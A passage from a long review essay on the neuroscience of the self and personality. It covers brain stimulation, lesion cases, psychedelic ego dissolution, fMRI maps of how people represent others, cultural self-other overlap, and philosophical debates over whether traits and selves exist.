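Researchers have also used brain stimulation to study how people judge their own bodies. In three small studies in the review by Bao and colleagues, people watched their own face blend into someone else's. They were more likely to judge an ambiguous face to be their own after 20 minutes of slow magnetic pulses over the right inferior parietal lobule. In a study of 60 people, current intended to excite roughly the same area made them less likely to judge an ambiguous face to be their own. These opposite effects make sense because slow pulses usually make the cortex less excitable. The studies tested whether people recognized their face in a picture, which is different from feeling that they have a body.

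In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand in the same rhythm. Many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and when they point to their real hand, they point too close to the rubber one. Four studies found that magnetic pulses over the motor cortex, which controls movement, strengthened the illusion.

In two other studies, pulses over the left inferior parietal lobule or part of the premotor cortex reduced people's errors in judging where their hand was, but didn't change how strongly they felt that the rubber hand belonged to them. Two aspects of the bodily self, the sense of where one's hand is and the sense that it is one's own, may therefore depend on partly different processes.

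More direct evidence comes from electrodes that surgeons implant in the brains of some patients with epilepsy to find where seizures begin. Researchers can pass small currents through the electrodes while the patient describes what happens. In 2023, Dian Lyu, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported on nine patients with electrodes in the precuneus and nearby regions. Stimulating the front part of the precuneus disturbed the patients' sense of their body and its position in space, producing sensations such as floating. The sites that produced these effects were just outside the default mode network but connected to it.

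This is much better evidence of control than the scalp studies offer, because the current reached a known part of the midline and the experience changed immediately. But it concerns the bodily self. A patient who feels that she is floating still has experiences that seem to be hers, and she can describe them to the doctor. There is also no reason to think that her opinion of her own character has changed.

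### Living without the medial prefrontal cortex

An injury can destroy much more tissue than a magnetic pulse can disrupt. Mainz and colleagues describe a 2012 study, led by Carissa Philippi, in which patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex lacked the usual memory advantage for words related to oneself. This result and the case of J.S., the man who could rate his nurse's traits consistently but not his own, suggest that the region is needed for some normal uses of self-knowledge.

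The medial prefrontal cortex doesn't seem to be needed for having a self. Philippi and colleagues described a man with extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, three regions that researchers had proposed as critical for self-awareness. His medial temporal lobes were damaged too, and he had severe amnesia. Yet he recognized himself, could tell his own actions from other people's, and had a stable idea of what he was like.

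His case is strong evidence against the idea that the sense of being a subject depends on those regions. But he is only one person, and some tissue in those regions may have survived, or other regions may have taken over their functions after the illness. Areas further back along the midline were also largely spared, and the researchers suggested that self-awareness depends on interactions between those areas, the thalamus and the brainstem.

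His stable self-concept is harder to reconcile with the case of J.S., though the two men had different injuries and took different tests. Perhaps the medial prefrontal cortex helps people make fine judgments about their traits, while a general idea of one's character can survive without it. That would also explain why the patients in Philippi's other study could lose a memory advantage but keep their sense of who they were.

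### Psychedelics and the disappearing ego

Stimulation did not remove the sense of being a subject in any of the studies, but psychedelic drugs can. In ego dissolution, the boundary between oneself and the world fades, and some people report that the self disappeared altogether. This can be blissful or terrifying. *Synergistic, multi-level understanding of psychedelics* (Shinozuka, Jerotic and colleagues, 2024) pooled questionnaire scores and found that medium doses of LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, produced higher ratings for interconnectedness than for anxious ego dissolution.

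Psychedelics are known to act first in the brain by activating serotonin 2A receptors. Shinozuka and colleagues cite several studies in which a drug that blocks these receptors eliminated the subjective effects, so activating them is necessary for ego dissolution under psychedelics. But activating them also causes hallucinations and strong emotions, which makes it a very unspecific way to control the sense of self.

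How the drug's action at the receptor leads to the experience is much less clear. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues scanned 15 people who received psilocybin through a vein. Activity fell in several regions, including the posterior cingulate cortex, which also showed less functional connectivity with the medial prefrontal cortex. These two regions are the main hubs of the default mode network. The findings led to an attractive explanation in which the network maintains the self and psychedelics dissolve the self by breaking up the network. Popular accounts went further, claiming that the drugs switch the network off, a claim that Shinozuka and colleagues call "wrong and misleading".

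Even the early studies didn't all link ego dissolution to the default mode network. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* (Beneš, Páleníček and Horáček, 2025) summarizes 71 studies. In one by Alexander Lebedev and colleagues, people who reported more ego dissolution on psilocybin had weaker connectivity between the medial temporal lobe and the cortex, less communication between the hemispheres, and a less unified salience network, which responds to important events. Enzo Tagliazucchi and colleagues found that ego dissolution on LSD went with higher connectivity across the whole brain. Another LSD analysis linked it to a weaker connection between two regions involved in memory and navigation. A later psilocybin study gave the original idea some support by linking ego dissolution to weaker connectivity between the default mode network's two hubs.

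In *The Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Ego Dissolution*, Coleman, Shinozuka and colleagues (2025) found that ego dissolution on LSD was associated with stronger connectivity between the outer prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and a visual area that responds to faces. None of these regions belongs to the core of the default mode network.

These results are less independent than they look. Coleman and colleagues used data from 15 people in an LSD experiment that Carhart-Harris and colleagues published in 2016, and Tagliazucchi's team used data from the same experiment. Shinozuka and colleagues count at least seven reanalyses of its connectivity data. If many teams search the same brains with different methods, they are likely to find several correlates of ego dissolution, and some will be due to chance. With 15 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant even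 in a single test, so the published estimates are probably too high.

### Why giving a drug doesn't settle the matter

Giving someone LSD intervenes on the whole brain at once. If connectivity falls and the sense of self fades, the drug may have caused both without the first change causing the second. Comparing people who took the same dose doesn't solve this, because they absorb different amounts. Beneš and colleagues, for example, describe a study in which people with more of psilocybin's active form in their blood had both stronger subjective effects and less unified brain networks.

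Suppose the amount of drug in the blood correlates at 0.6 with both ego dissolution and the loss of network connectivity, and nothing else connects them. Ego dissolution and the loss of connectivity will still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Studies could therefore find this correlation repeatedly even if the loss of connectivity doesn't cause ego dissolution. To test properly whether it does, researchers would have to weaken the network without the drug, or give the drug while keeping the network intact.

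Other drugs provide a rough version of the first test. According to Shinozuka and colleagues, alcohol and amphetamines also reduce connectivity within the default mode network, but they don't typically cause ego dissolution. So weaker connectivity within the network isn't enough to cause it. Psychedelics may weaken connectivity more, or weaken different connections, but a defender of the explanation would then have to specify how much weakening it takes or which connections matter.

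### Eleven data sets together

There is also some doubt about whether psychedelics reliably weaken the network. The largest analysis so far, *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (Girn, Doss and colleagues, 2026), pooled 11 data sets covering 267 people who had taken psilocybin, LSD, mescaline, DMT or ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT. Earlier studies had disagreed, partly because each team processed its scans differently. Two groups had reported nearly opposite maps of which regions became more connected to the rest of the brain. Girn and colleagues processed all the scans the same way and estimated a range of plausible effects for each drug, allowing for differences between studies.

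The firmest result was increased connectivity between association networks and the networks for vision, touch and movement. Association networks, which include the default mode network, deal with abstract thought and planning, and normally work more separately from the other networks. The effect was clearest for LSD and psilocybin, which had the most participants.

Psychedelics caused weak to moderate reductions in connectivity within brain networks, and these varied between drugs. The reductions were most consistent in the visual and movement networks. The estimated changes were close to zero in all but one of the default mode network's three subdivisions. This pattern is unexpected if psychedelics dissolve the self by breaking up the default mode network.

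The firmer result doesn't explain ego dissolution either. In nearly all of the data sets, Girn and colleagues compared people on a psychedelic with people on a placebo, so their result describes the psychedelic state as a whole. Stronger links between brain areas involved in abstract thought and vision might have more to do with hallucinations than with losing the self. People also move more in the scanner on these drugs. The researchers found that movement didn't produce the same pattern, but it may still account for part of the effect.

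A meta-analysis of connectivity in a 2024 paper by Shinozuka and colleagues seems to contradict the null result. It found significantly lower connectivity within the default mode network and higher connectivity between most pairs of networks. The difference may come from the method. Shinozuka and colleagues didn't have the original scans, so they took the connections that 12 studies had reported as significantly changed and calculated a weighted tally for each network. If four of a network's 100 connections weaken significantly and the other 96 barely change, the tally would be negative even though the average change is close to zero. The tally is good for detecting the direction of the reported changes, but gives little information about their size across the network.

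The tally also depends on which regions researchers count as part of the network. For LSD alone, connectivity within the default mode network increased, largely because one study had reported changes in regions that many researchers don't consider core parts of it. Shinozuka and colleagues rated their certainty in the connectivity evidence as low. Both analyses found more connectivity between networks, but they draw on many of the same experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

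### The self can go while the personality stays

Ego dissolution affects the sense of being a subject, and often the bodily self as well, since some people also feel that they have left their bodies. It doesn't necessarily remove people's traits, because someone can go a few hours without showing a trait and still have it. For example, people lose the sense of self every night in dreamless sleep but still have traits such as irritability when they wake.

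The reverse can happen too. After frontal damage, people may become tactless or reckless for years while still feeling that they are someone. So the sense of being a subject and personality traits probably depend on at least partly different things in the brain. Finding the brain change that dissolves the self wouldn't by itself explain why one person is more neurotic than another.

Psychedelics may still change a trait slightly. Beneš and colleagues list an LSD study in which people whose brain activity became more unpredictable on the drug tended to become more open to experience two weeks later. By then the drug had worn off and their sense of self had returned, so this change would be separate from ego dissolution. The finding also comes from the 2016 LSD experiment, which had only 20 participants.

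## How does the brain represent other people, and does the self overlap with them?

The medial prefrontal cortex responds when people judge themselves, and also when they judge a friend, a president or a stranger. This region may help hold a description of each person someone knows. If so, researchers should be able to tell from a brain scan whom someone is thinking about, and to measure how closely their description of a friend resembles their description of themselves.

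A description like this is the perceiver's idea of someone, and it can be wrong, just as people can be wrong about their own traits.

### Which of four strangers?

In 2014 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published an experiment with Nathan Spreng and colleagues on how the brain represents personalities. As Scientific American's *Brain Researchers Can Detect Who We Are Thinking About* describes it, the researchers told 19 volunteers about four invented people, but said they were real. Two were agreeable and two were cold, and each pair had one outgoing and one shy person. According to OnFiction's *Mental models* (2015), the characters also had names and photographs. In a brain scanner, the volunteers imagined how each character would behave in a particular situation, such as when someone spills a drink in a bar.

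A classifier could use activity in the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex to identify which of the four characters a volunteer was imagining. Activity in other regions differed between agreeable and cold characters, or between outgoing and shy ones. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the brain codes traits separately, and that the medial prefrontal cortex combines them into a "personality model" for predicting what someone will do.

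Sources disagree about the first part of this conclusion. The paper's abstract, which Bownds (2014) quotes in *Brain activity can reveal whom someone is thinking about*, links agreeableness to the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, and extraversion to the posterior cingulate cortex. A commentary by Freeman and Stolier (2014), *The medial prefrontal cortex in constructing personality models*, reverses these pairings.

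Freeman and Stolier mainly question what the patterns represent. Imagining a cold person may make a volunteer feel dislike, and imagining an outgoing one may bring a cheerful mood to mind. A classifier could use either reaction even if the brain had no code for agreeableness or extraversion. The characters also had different names and photographs, so a region could have a different pattern for each of the four people without representing their personalities. They suggest testing more traits, with several levels of each instead of just high and low.

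Raykov, Keidel and colleagues (2021), in *Activation of Person Knowledge in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, used characters that participants had got to know more naturally. Participants spent a week watching six episodes of one of two sitcoms, each about a young couple. They then watched 20 new scenes in the scanner, half from each show and all in unfamiliar places. Patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex were more alike across scenes when participants knew the characters. Each show was familiar to only some of the participants, so the scenes themselves can't easily explain this. The region seems to use knowledge about particular people, though that knowledge could include a couple's history and jokes as well as their traits.

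### Describing many people with a few numbers

A few dimensions can describe a great many people, whereas nobody could learn a separate brain pattern for every possible personality. Rating people on three independent scales, with ten distinguishable levels each, gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible descriptions. People with similar ratings are close together in this space, like towns with similar coordinates on a map.

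Researchers can test whether brain activity follows such a map with an encoding model, which predicts the activity in each small cube of tissue from a person's coordinates. With three dimensions, the predicted activity in cube *v* when someone thinks about person *p* is

a(v, p) = w₁(v)x₁(p) + w₂(v)x₂(p) + w₃(v)x₃(p),

where the x values are the person's coordinates and the w values are weights that the model learns for that cube. For example, if a cube's weights are 2, −1 and 3, and a celebrity's coordinates are 1, 2 and 0.5, the prediction is 2 − 2 + 1.5 = 1.5. Doing this for thousands of cubes gives a predicted pattern. If the dimensions matter, the model should also predict the pattern for a celebrity whose scans it never used.

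Mark Thornton and Jason Mitchell applied this method in a 2018 study. They scanned 29 people as they judged how well 12 statements fitted 60 famous people, for example whether the television presenter Bill Nye would like to learn karate. Online volunteers had rated the same celebrities on 13 traits, most of which came from four existing theories of how people perceive each other, including the Big Five.

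Thornton reports in *Using the brain to map our understanding of 'person-space'* that all four theories predicted brain patterns well above chance. A model that combined the 13 traits into three dimensions, called power, valence (how positive someone seems) and sociality, did better than any of the four theories. It achieved about two-thirds of the accuracy that Thornton and Mitchell estimated for an ideal theory, though Thornton thinks this is probably somewhat too high. The models also worked for participants whose scans weren't used to build them, so different people's ideas of the same celebrity must produce partly similar patterns.

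The four theories performed about equally well, which makes it hard to argue that the brain uses one of them in particular. People whom raters consider warm are usually also rated as agreeable and trustworthy, so several sets of labels can describe much the same differences between people. The two-thirds figure also applies only to regions that the researchers had selected for their consistent responses to the celebrities.

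It is less clear that the map covers people we know personally. In an earlier study, Thornton and Mitchell had participants imagine 20 friends, relatives and colleagues in six settings, such as shopping for groceries or waiting for a doctor. Several regions, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, had consistent patterns for the same person across settings. But the study found only tentative support for any of the established dimensions. Thornton attributes this mostly to having less data and less reliable ratings, but he also mentions that people may rely more on general dimensions when they think about celebrities. This makes sense, because most of us know a lot about the people close to us that three dimensions wouldn't capture.

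### A map of moods

The same approach works for mental states, which come and go. Diana Tamir, Thornton and colleagues (2016) had online volunteers rate 166 states on 16 dimensions from earlier theories. Many dimensions overlapped, so the researchers reduced them to four. They then scanned 20 people while they saw the names of 60 states, 16 times each, and chose which of two situations would cause more of that state in someone else. For embarrassment, the choice might be between forgetting someone's name and snorting while laughing.

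Mental states that were similar in rationality (as opposed to emotion), social impact and valence tended to have similar brain patterns. The fourth dimension, whether a state is uniquely human and purely mental, made no significant difference. According to Thornton's *Pop summary of Tamir, Thornton, Contreras & Mitchell (2016) PNAS*, the first three dimensions account for about 47 per cent of the variation in how the brain represents other people's states. A larger analysis in 2020 compared 58 candidate dimensions, using four data sets and more than 113 participants. The same three did best, and explained about 80 per cent of the reliable variation.

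These percentages are shares of the reliable variation, which excludes noise. Suppose a model correlates at 0.5 with a measure of how similar the brain patterns are, and so explains 25 per cent of the variation. If only 36 per cent of the variation would appear again in a second set of scans, the model explains 25/36, or 69 per cent, of what any model could explain. This is a fair way to judge a theory, but it doesn't measure how much of a person's thinking can be read from the scans.

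The names of the dimensions aren't settled either. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* presents evidence for dimensions of social desirability and emotion, and for a contribution from language. It suggests that social desirability may be related to what Tamir and colleagues called social impact.

### People as the sum of their states

We could describe Bill Nye as curious, or we could say that he is often in a state of curiosity. Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019), in *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience*, tested whether the brain's pattern for a person is a weighted sum of its patterns for states:

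pattern for a person = Σ (how often they are in a state × pattern for that state).

They took the state patterns from the 2016 experiment and from another with 28 people and 15 states, and the celebrity patterns from Thornton and Mitchell's 29 participants. Online volunteers rated how often each celebrity experienced each state. Nye's weight for patience was 0.086, compared with about 0.067 for each state if all 15 were equally common.

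The reconstructed Nye pattern resembled the real Nye pattern more than other celebrities' patterns, and the same was true of the celebrities in general. The average difference in correlation was only 0.036 with the 15 states and 0.021 with the 60. But the difference was consistent across participants, and the state and celebrity patterns came from different people doing different tasks, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

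Thornton and colleagues also compared how well the summed states and the three trait dimensions predicted which celebrities would evoke similar brain patterns. Within individual participants, the average correlation was 0.10 for states and 0.07 for traits, falling to 0.07 and 0.02 when they controlled each for the other. After averaging over participants and correcting for noise, they estimated that summed states explained 70.2 per cent of the reliable variation. States also better predicted which celebrities people would call similar.

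The title of their paper is stronger than these results justify. The two accounts are also more alike than they seem. Suppose each state has a position on the valence scale, with joy at 2 and anger at −2. Someone who is joyful three-quarters of the time and angry the rest has an average position of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. Adding up states this way places the person on the same scale, much as a trait would. Thornton and colleagues accept that summed states may just be one kind of trait. Other traits are harder to reduce to states, such as trustworthiness, which isn't something people feel from moment to moment. Neither account explains how we remember facts about particular people, such as a friend's birthday.

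A later preregistered study extended the idea to actions (*Neural representations of situations and mental states are composed of sums of representations of the actions they afford*). The paper also describes earlier work in which the pattern for a state resembled the patterns for states that tend to follow it, as regret follows rage. A description made of states would then help people predict what someone will feel next.

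### Whose traits does the pattern describe?

In all of these experiments, the traits and states belong to the person the participant is thinking about. This is clearest in the experiment by Hassabis and colleagues, because the characters were invented. They had no brains of their own, yet the volunteers' brains had a different pattern for each one. Similarly, the ratings of Bill Nye's curiosity came from people who had mostly seen him on television, and a model could predict their brain patterns perfectly even if Nye were not curious.

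These patterns also differ from the volunteer's own traits. A shy person can imagine an outgoing one without becoming outgoing.

The persona direction for one of a model's characters may be more like the brain's pattern for an imagined person than like the basis of someone's own personality. But adding a persona direction to a model changes how it behaves, and nobody has shown that inducing the patterns in these scans would change how a volunteer behaves.

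### Friends, celebrities and the self

If the brain places other people on a map, it may place the self there too. Courtney and Meyer (2020), in *Self-other representation in the social brain reflects social connection*, scanned 43 people while they rated how well adjectives described 16 people: themselves, five people close to them, five acquaintances and five celebrities. Afterwards they rated how close they felt to each person from 1 to 100. The average ratings were 83 for the people close to them, 46 for acquaintances and 8 for celebrities.

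Courtney and Meyer found that average activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose steadily with a person's closeness to the participant. The patterns of activity fell into three groups, one for the self, one for friends and acquaintances, and one for celebrities. So the self was distinct even from the people closest to the participant. Courtney and Meyer chose these groups after looking at the patterns, but a separate clustering analysis also supported three groups.

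The brain's pattern for the self was more similar to its patterns for close others than to those for acquaintances and celebrities (p = 0.007). The evidence that similarity increases gradually with closeness is weaker. Similarity to the self didn't rise significantly from celebrities to acquaintances to close others, and its link with closeness ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

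The researchers searched the whole brain for regions where activity for closer people was more similar to activity for the self, and found areas in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex. But the largest and strongest result was in the visual cortex, which would not be expected to track friendship. That result may reflect differences in the names on the screen, for example if celebrities' names were longer. If so, part of the result in the other regions might have a similar explanation.

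Closeness is also hard to separate from familiarity and similarity. People rated those close to them as more familiar and more similar to themselves, and these ratings correlated so strongly (above 0.71) that Courtney and Meyer couldn't test them separately. In another experiment, American Democrats and Republicans judged politicians, and their medial prefrontal cortex responded more to the ones they knew well, regardless of how they felt about them. Perhaps the region responds to how much we know about someone, and we know most about ourselves and our friends.

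Courtney and Meyer's best-known finding is that lonelier people had less similar activity patterns for themselves and others in the medial prefrontal cortex. The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests, because the test treated 615 comparisons, 15 from each of 41 people, as independent. Loneliness differs only between people, so the study has only 41 data points for loneliness. In the posterior cingulate cortex, lonelier people had *more* similar patterns for themselves and others.

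Other work suggests that the self is both distinct and connected to others by degrees. *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition* reports brain patterns along a scale from the present self to a distant person, the Queen. The patterns differed most between self and other, and social distance made smaller differences on each side of that division. In *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others*, the brain patterns for different states were further apart when people thought about their own mind than when they thought about someone else's. For example, someone may distinguish between being nervous and being excited in herself, but treat them as much the same in a stranger. People's ratings showed this too, but the effect was small, and the difference between the self and a close other was not significant.

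### Does the self include one's mother?

Psychologists have long argued that the boundary between self and others depends on culture. *Cultural differences in beliefs and believing about the self* summarizes a theory that Western cultures teach people to see themselves as independent individuals with their own traits, while East Asian cultures teach them to see themselves as connected to others. If the brain reflects this difference, it should represent close relatives and the self more similarly in people from East Asian cultures than in people from Western ones.

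In 2007, Ying Zhu and colleagues ran the first well-known test. They asked 13 Chinese and 13 Western students to judge whether adjectives described themselves, their mother or a public figure. In the medial prefrontal cortex, activity for self and mother overlapped in the Chinese students but not in the Western students.

A study with 13 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if the difference is more than one standard deviation. A significant response to mothers in one group but not the other wouldn't show that the groups differ.

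*Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* reviews later studies that support the finding. Some primed people by reminding them of one culture or the other just before the task. Bicultural people in Hong Kong showed the overlap between self and mother after seeing Chinese symbols, but not after seeing Western ones. In another experiment, the medial prefrontal cortex responded differently to general statements ("I am polite") and statements about a situation ("I am polite when I talk to my mother"), depending on whether people saw themselves as independent or interdependent. Priming Asian Americans with one view or the other had a similar effect.

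Priming is a good design in principle, because researchers can randomly assign people to a prime but not to a culture. But many other priming effects in psychology have failed to replicate, so these experiments need to be repeated with more people before anyone relies on them.

*Sociocultural patterning of neural activity during self-reflection*, by Ma, Bang and colleagues, reports a larger comparison, of Chinese and Danish adults. The Danes showed more activity related to the self in the medial prefrontal cortex, which agrees with the theory's claim that Westerners pay more attention to themselves as individuals. This doesn't replicate the 2007 result, though, because a stronger response to the self doesn't show whether the response to one's mother is similar.

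### How strong is the cultural difference?

The best evidence on whether Chinese people represent themselves and their mothers in the same way comes from Feng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representations of the multidimensional self in the cortical midline structures*. They scanned 69 students in Beijing, who judged the personality, appearance and social roles of themselves, their mother and a celebrity. Activity patterns in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex distinguished the self from the mother as well as from the celebrity, so the overlap that Zhu and colleagues saw in average activity doesn't mean that self and mother share one representation. The patterns could still be more alike in Chinese people than in Westerners, because the study had no Western group.

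Evidence from Westerners also makes the cultural contrast less sharp. Courtney and Meyer, working at an American college, also found that close others were more like the self. Several earlier studies with no East Asian participants reported similar activity for the self and close others. If Westerners also show some overlap, the cultural difference can only be one of degree.

Closeness could explain much of that difference. If Chinese students feel closer to their mothers than Western students do, or just talk to them more often, their brains might show more overlap between self and mother even if both groups have the same kind of self. To test this, researchers could compare people from both cultures who feel equally close to their mothers, or have everyone choose the person they feel closest to.

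The overlap also doesn't seem to extend equally to everyone in one's group. In *The Neural Representation of Relational- and Collective-Self*, Chinese participants judged whether words described their mother or Chinese people in general. Both judgments engaged the medial prefrontal cortex more than a control task did, but the response was stronger for the mother. An interdependent self, if there is one, may be connected mainly to particular people. Even for the mother, results depend on the task. In *Neural Representations of the Self and the Mother for Chinese Individuals* (Wuyun, Shu and colleagues, 2014), Chinese participants listened to names, and part of the temporal lobe responded more to their own name than to their mother's.

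In 2016, Vivian Vignoles and colleagues published surveys of adults from 33 countries that also raised doubts about the theory itself. The researchers found seven different ways of being independent or interdependent. For instance, someone can rely on other people for decisions but still value being different from them. Some of the predicted cultural differences appeared, but a single contrast between independent and interdependent selves described the results poorly. Experiments that compare students from one Asian country with students from one Western country can't show which of these differences, if any, affects the brain.

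### A boundary that moves

These studies suggest that the brain represents the self less distinctly than one might expect. The brain distinguishes the self from other people, and several teams have found this difference in the same midline regions. But the size of the difference depends on the other person. The self overlaps more with a close friend than with a celebrity, and its overlap with one's mother may be greater for people in Beijing than for people in Copenhagen.

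This affects the test of sameness, because two people could differ in how much of their self-description they share with others. It could also affect stability. If the priming results hold up, a few pictures can move the boundary between self and others, so the same person could have a more independent self in the morning than in the afternoon. Their traits wouldn't necessarily change, since a shy woman can come to think of her outgoing sister as part of herself and still be shy.

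## Is there a trait or a self to be located at all?

Researchers looking for the basis of personality in the brain have mostly found weak, scattered links. Each trait may depend on many small features of the brain. But some psychologists and philosophers think there may be no single thing to find, because a trait is only a summary of what someone does, or because the self is a useful fiction.

### Are traits causes?

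On the causal view, a trait is an inner condition that produces behaviour, much as the arrangement of atoms in glass makes it fragile. Ann worries, sleeps badly and puts off phone calls because of some condition in her, and that condition is her neuroticism. DeYoung's cybernetic theory is a version of this view. If the causal view is right, Ann's anxious habits should go together across situations, and changing the condition should change all of them.

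In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that behaviour varies too much between situations to be explained by broad, stable traits. People's trait scores rarely correlated above 0.3 with what they did in a particular situation. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had given thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between two different tests of honesty was only about 0.23, so a child who copied answers in class might well return money that wasn't theirs.

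This became the main argument for situationism, the view that situations explain behaviour better than broad traits do. John Doris took it further in *Lack of Character* (2002), relying on experiments like one by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973). In that experiment, 40 theology students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those running late. Doris concluded that people mostly have narrow traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, rather than courage in general. If he is right, we should not expect to find a brain system for courage.

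The numbers are less damaging than they look. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects of the situation in several famous experiments, including this one, were equivalent to correlations of about 0.4, not much above Mischel's limit for traits. Weak correlations between single acts can also add up to a strong tendency. If any two acts correlate at *r*, the average of *k* acts correlates with the average of *k* others at

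*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If single honesty tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, the average of nine tests would correlate at 0.73 with the average of nine others. Seymour Epstein found the same pattern in people's daily records in 1979. Records from single days correlated weakly, but averages over about two weeks often correlated above 0.8.

Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that this mainly shows people repeating themselves in similar situations. Among the college students they studied, different kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as attending class and keeping a tidy room, correlated at only about 0.13. But at that level, the average of 20 such behaviours would correlate at 0.75 with the average of another 20. So broad traits exist, even though situationists are right that a trait is a poor guide to what someone will do next.

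### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, proposed a description that accommodates both sides. Several times a day for two or three weeks, he had people report how they were behaving at that moment. The typical person showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait. But people's averages in one part of the study correlated almost perfectly with their averages in another.

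Fleeson described a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. Suppose Ann's anxiety averages 4 and Bob's averages 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ann is the more anxious person, even though Bob will be more anxious than she is about a quarter of the time.

A distribution summarizes Ann's states over time, so it has no location in her brain. Its shape still needs an explanation, which could be a lasting condition in her brain or could be her job and family. Fleeson later combined the description with a theory of what causes the states, so treating traits as distributions doesn't rule out a realizer. It suggests looking for what makes Ann anxious at one moment and not at another, then asking why this happens to her so often.

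### Traits as networks

Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, reject the idea that a trait is the common cause of the feelings and habits associated with it. In their account, someone who likes people goes to parties, meets more people there and comes to like company even more. These feelings and habits sustain one another, and "extraversion" is a name for the cluster rather than for an underlying cause.

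A simple model shows why questionnaires have trouble testing this. Suppose three habits each have their own independent cause, *e*, with the same variance, and each habit also gets a push from the other two:

x₁ = e₁ + 0.25(x₂ + x₃),

and likewise for x₂ and x₃. Solving the equations gives x₁ = 1.2e₁ + 0.4e₂ + 0.4e₃. Each habit then has a variance of 1.76 and a covariance of 1.12 with each of the others, so every pair correlates at 0.64. A factor analysis would find one factor with a loading of 0.8 on every habit, and would fit perfectly, though the model contains no such factor.

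An intervention could distinguish the two accounts. If we force the first habit up by one unit in the model, the other two each rise by a third of a unit. If all three were only effects of a common cause, the other two wouldn't move. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson et al., 2019) came fairly close to this test. Students chose small weekly challenges, such as greeting a cashier, over a 15-week term, and those who completed more challenges changed more in the trait they were working on. The network account predicts this, but the students who completed the most challenges may have been changing anyway.

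Cramer and colleagues relied mainly on a map of correlations among questionnaire items, which can't settle the matter for the reason just given. The genetic evidence on neuroticism is mixed, since only some of the variants seem to act through a common factor. Both accounts may be partly true.

### How stable are people?

Defenders of traits usually reply to sceptics that people keep them for years. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits* (Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 studies that had measured the same people more than once. Trait scores taken about seven years apart correlated at 0.31 in early childhood, 0.64 around the age of 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. The correlation can be much weaker over a whole life. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris and colleagues, 2016) found little relation between teachers' ratings of 174 Scottish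 children and ratings of the same people 63 years later, though the raters were different and the sample was small.

Traits also predict what happens to people. Christopher Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, retested 78 published links between traits and outcomes such as job performance and divorce. About 87 per cent replicated, with effects on average about three-quarters as strong as the originals.

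This refutes the claim that broad traits are an illusion, but it doesn't show that each trait has one inner cause. A network of habits can settle into a state that lasts for decades, and a marriage or a career can keep someone calm for just as long. The weak and scattered links between traits and brain scans count against the simple causal view that each trait comes from one measurable condition that varies from person to person. They fit the network account well, but they also fit a causal view in which the condition has thousands of parts, so we can't use them to choose between the two.

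### The self as a centre of gravity

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, offers a different reason for not finding something in the brain. He compares a self to an object's centre of gravity, which for everyday objects is the same as the centre of mass, the average position of the parts weighted by their masses:

R = Σ mᵢrᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

If a light rod one metre long has a 3-kilogram ball at one end and a 1-kilogram ball at the other, its centre of gravity is 25 centimetres from the heavier ball. We can calculate this point, move it by adding weight, and use it to predict where the rod will balance. But it isn't a part of the rod, and a ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space inside it. Dennett imagines a machine whose centre of gravity always coincides with one iron atom, and argues that it would still be a mistake to say the atom is the centre of gravity.

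In Dennett's theory, people constantly tell stories about what they are doing and why, and the self is the main character of those stories. The self helps us predict and make sense of a person, but Dennett calls looking for it in the brain a "category mistake". He accepts that a self has a rough location, since three people on a park bench are three selves in a row, but he denies that neuroscientists could narrow that location down to particular brain cells.

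Nothing in the Sherlock Holmes stories settles whether he had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so the question has no answer. Dennett thinks selves, like fictional characters, can be indefinite, and that we make them more definite over time, as a novelist does with a character by writing a sequel. If someone has never faced a certain kind of choice, there may be no fact yet about what sort of person they are in that respect.

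In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Baker (2016) objects that a self-narrative can't by itself explain what makes someone one particular person, and that Dennett's ambiguous use of "us" hides the problem. Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, replies that the self is an abstraction, not an illusion. Like the Equator, it isn't made of anything, and like software, it depends on something physical. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, keeps Dennett's analogy between the self and a center of gravity but bases the self on a person's whole psychology instead of their story, which would bring the self closer to their traits.

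### The self as a model

Thomas Metzinger also denies that selves exist, but for another reason. In *Précis* (Metzinger, 2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he argues that there are only organisms, some of which have a self-model, a representation of the whole organism in its own brain. The model creates the experience of being someone because it is *transparent*, meaning that the brain can't detect the processing that produced it. We therefore don't experience it as a model, and seem to be in direct contact with ourselves.

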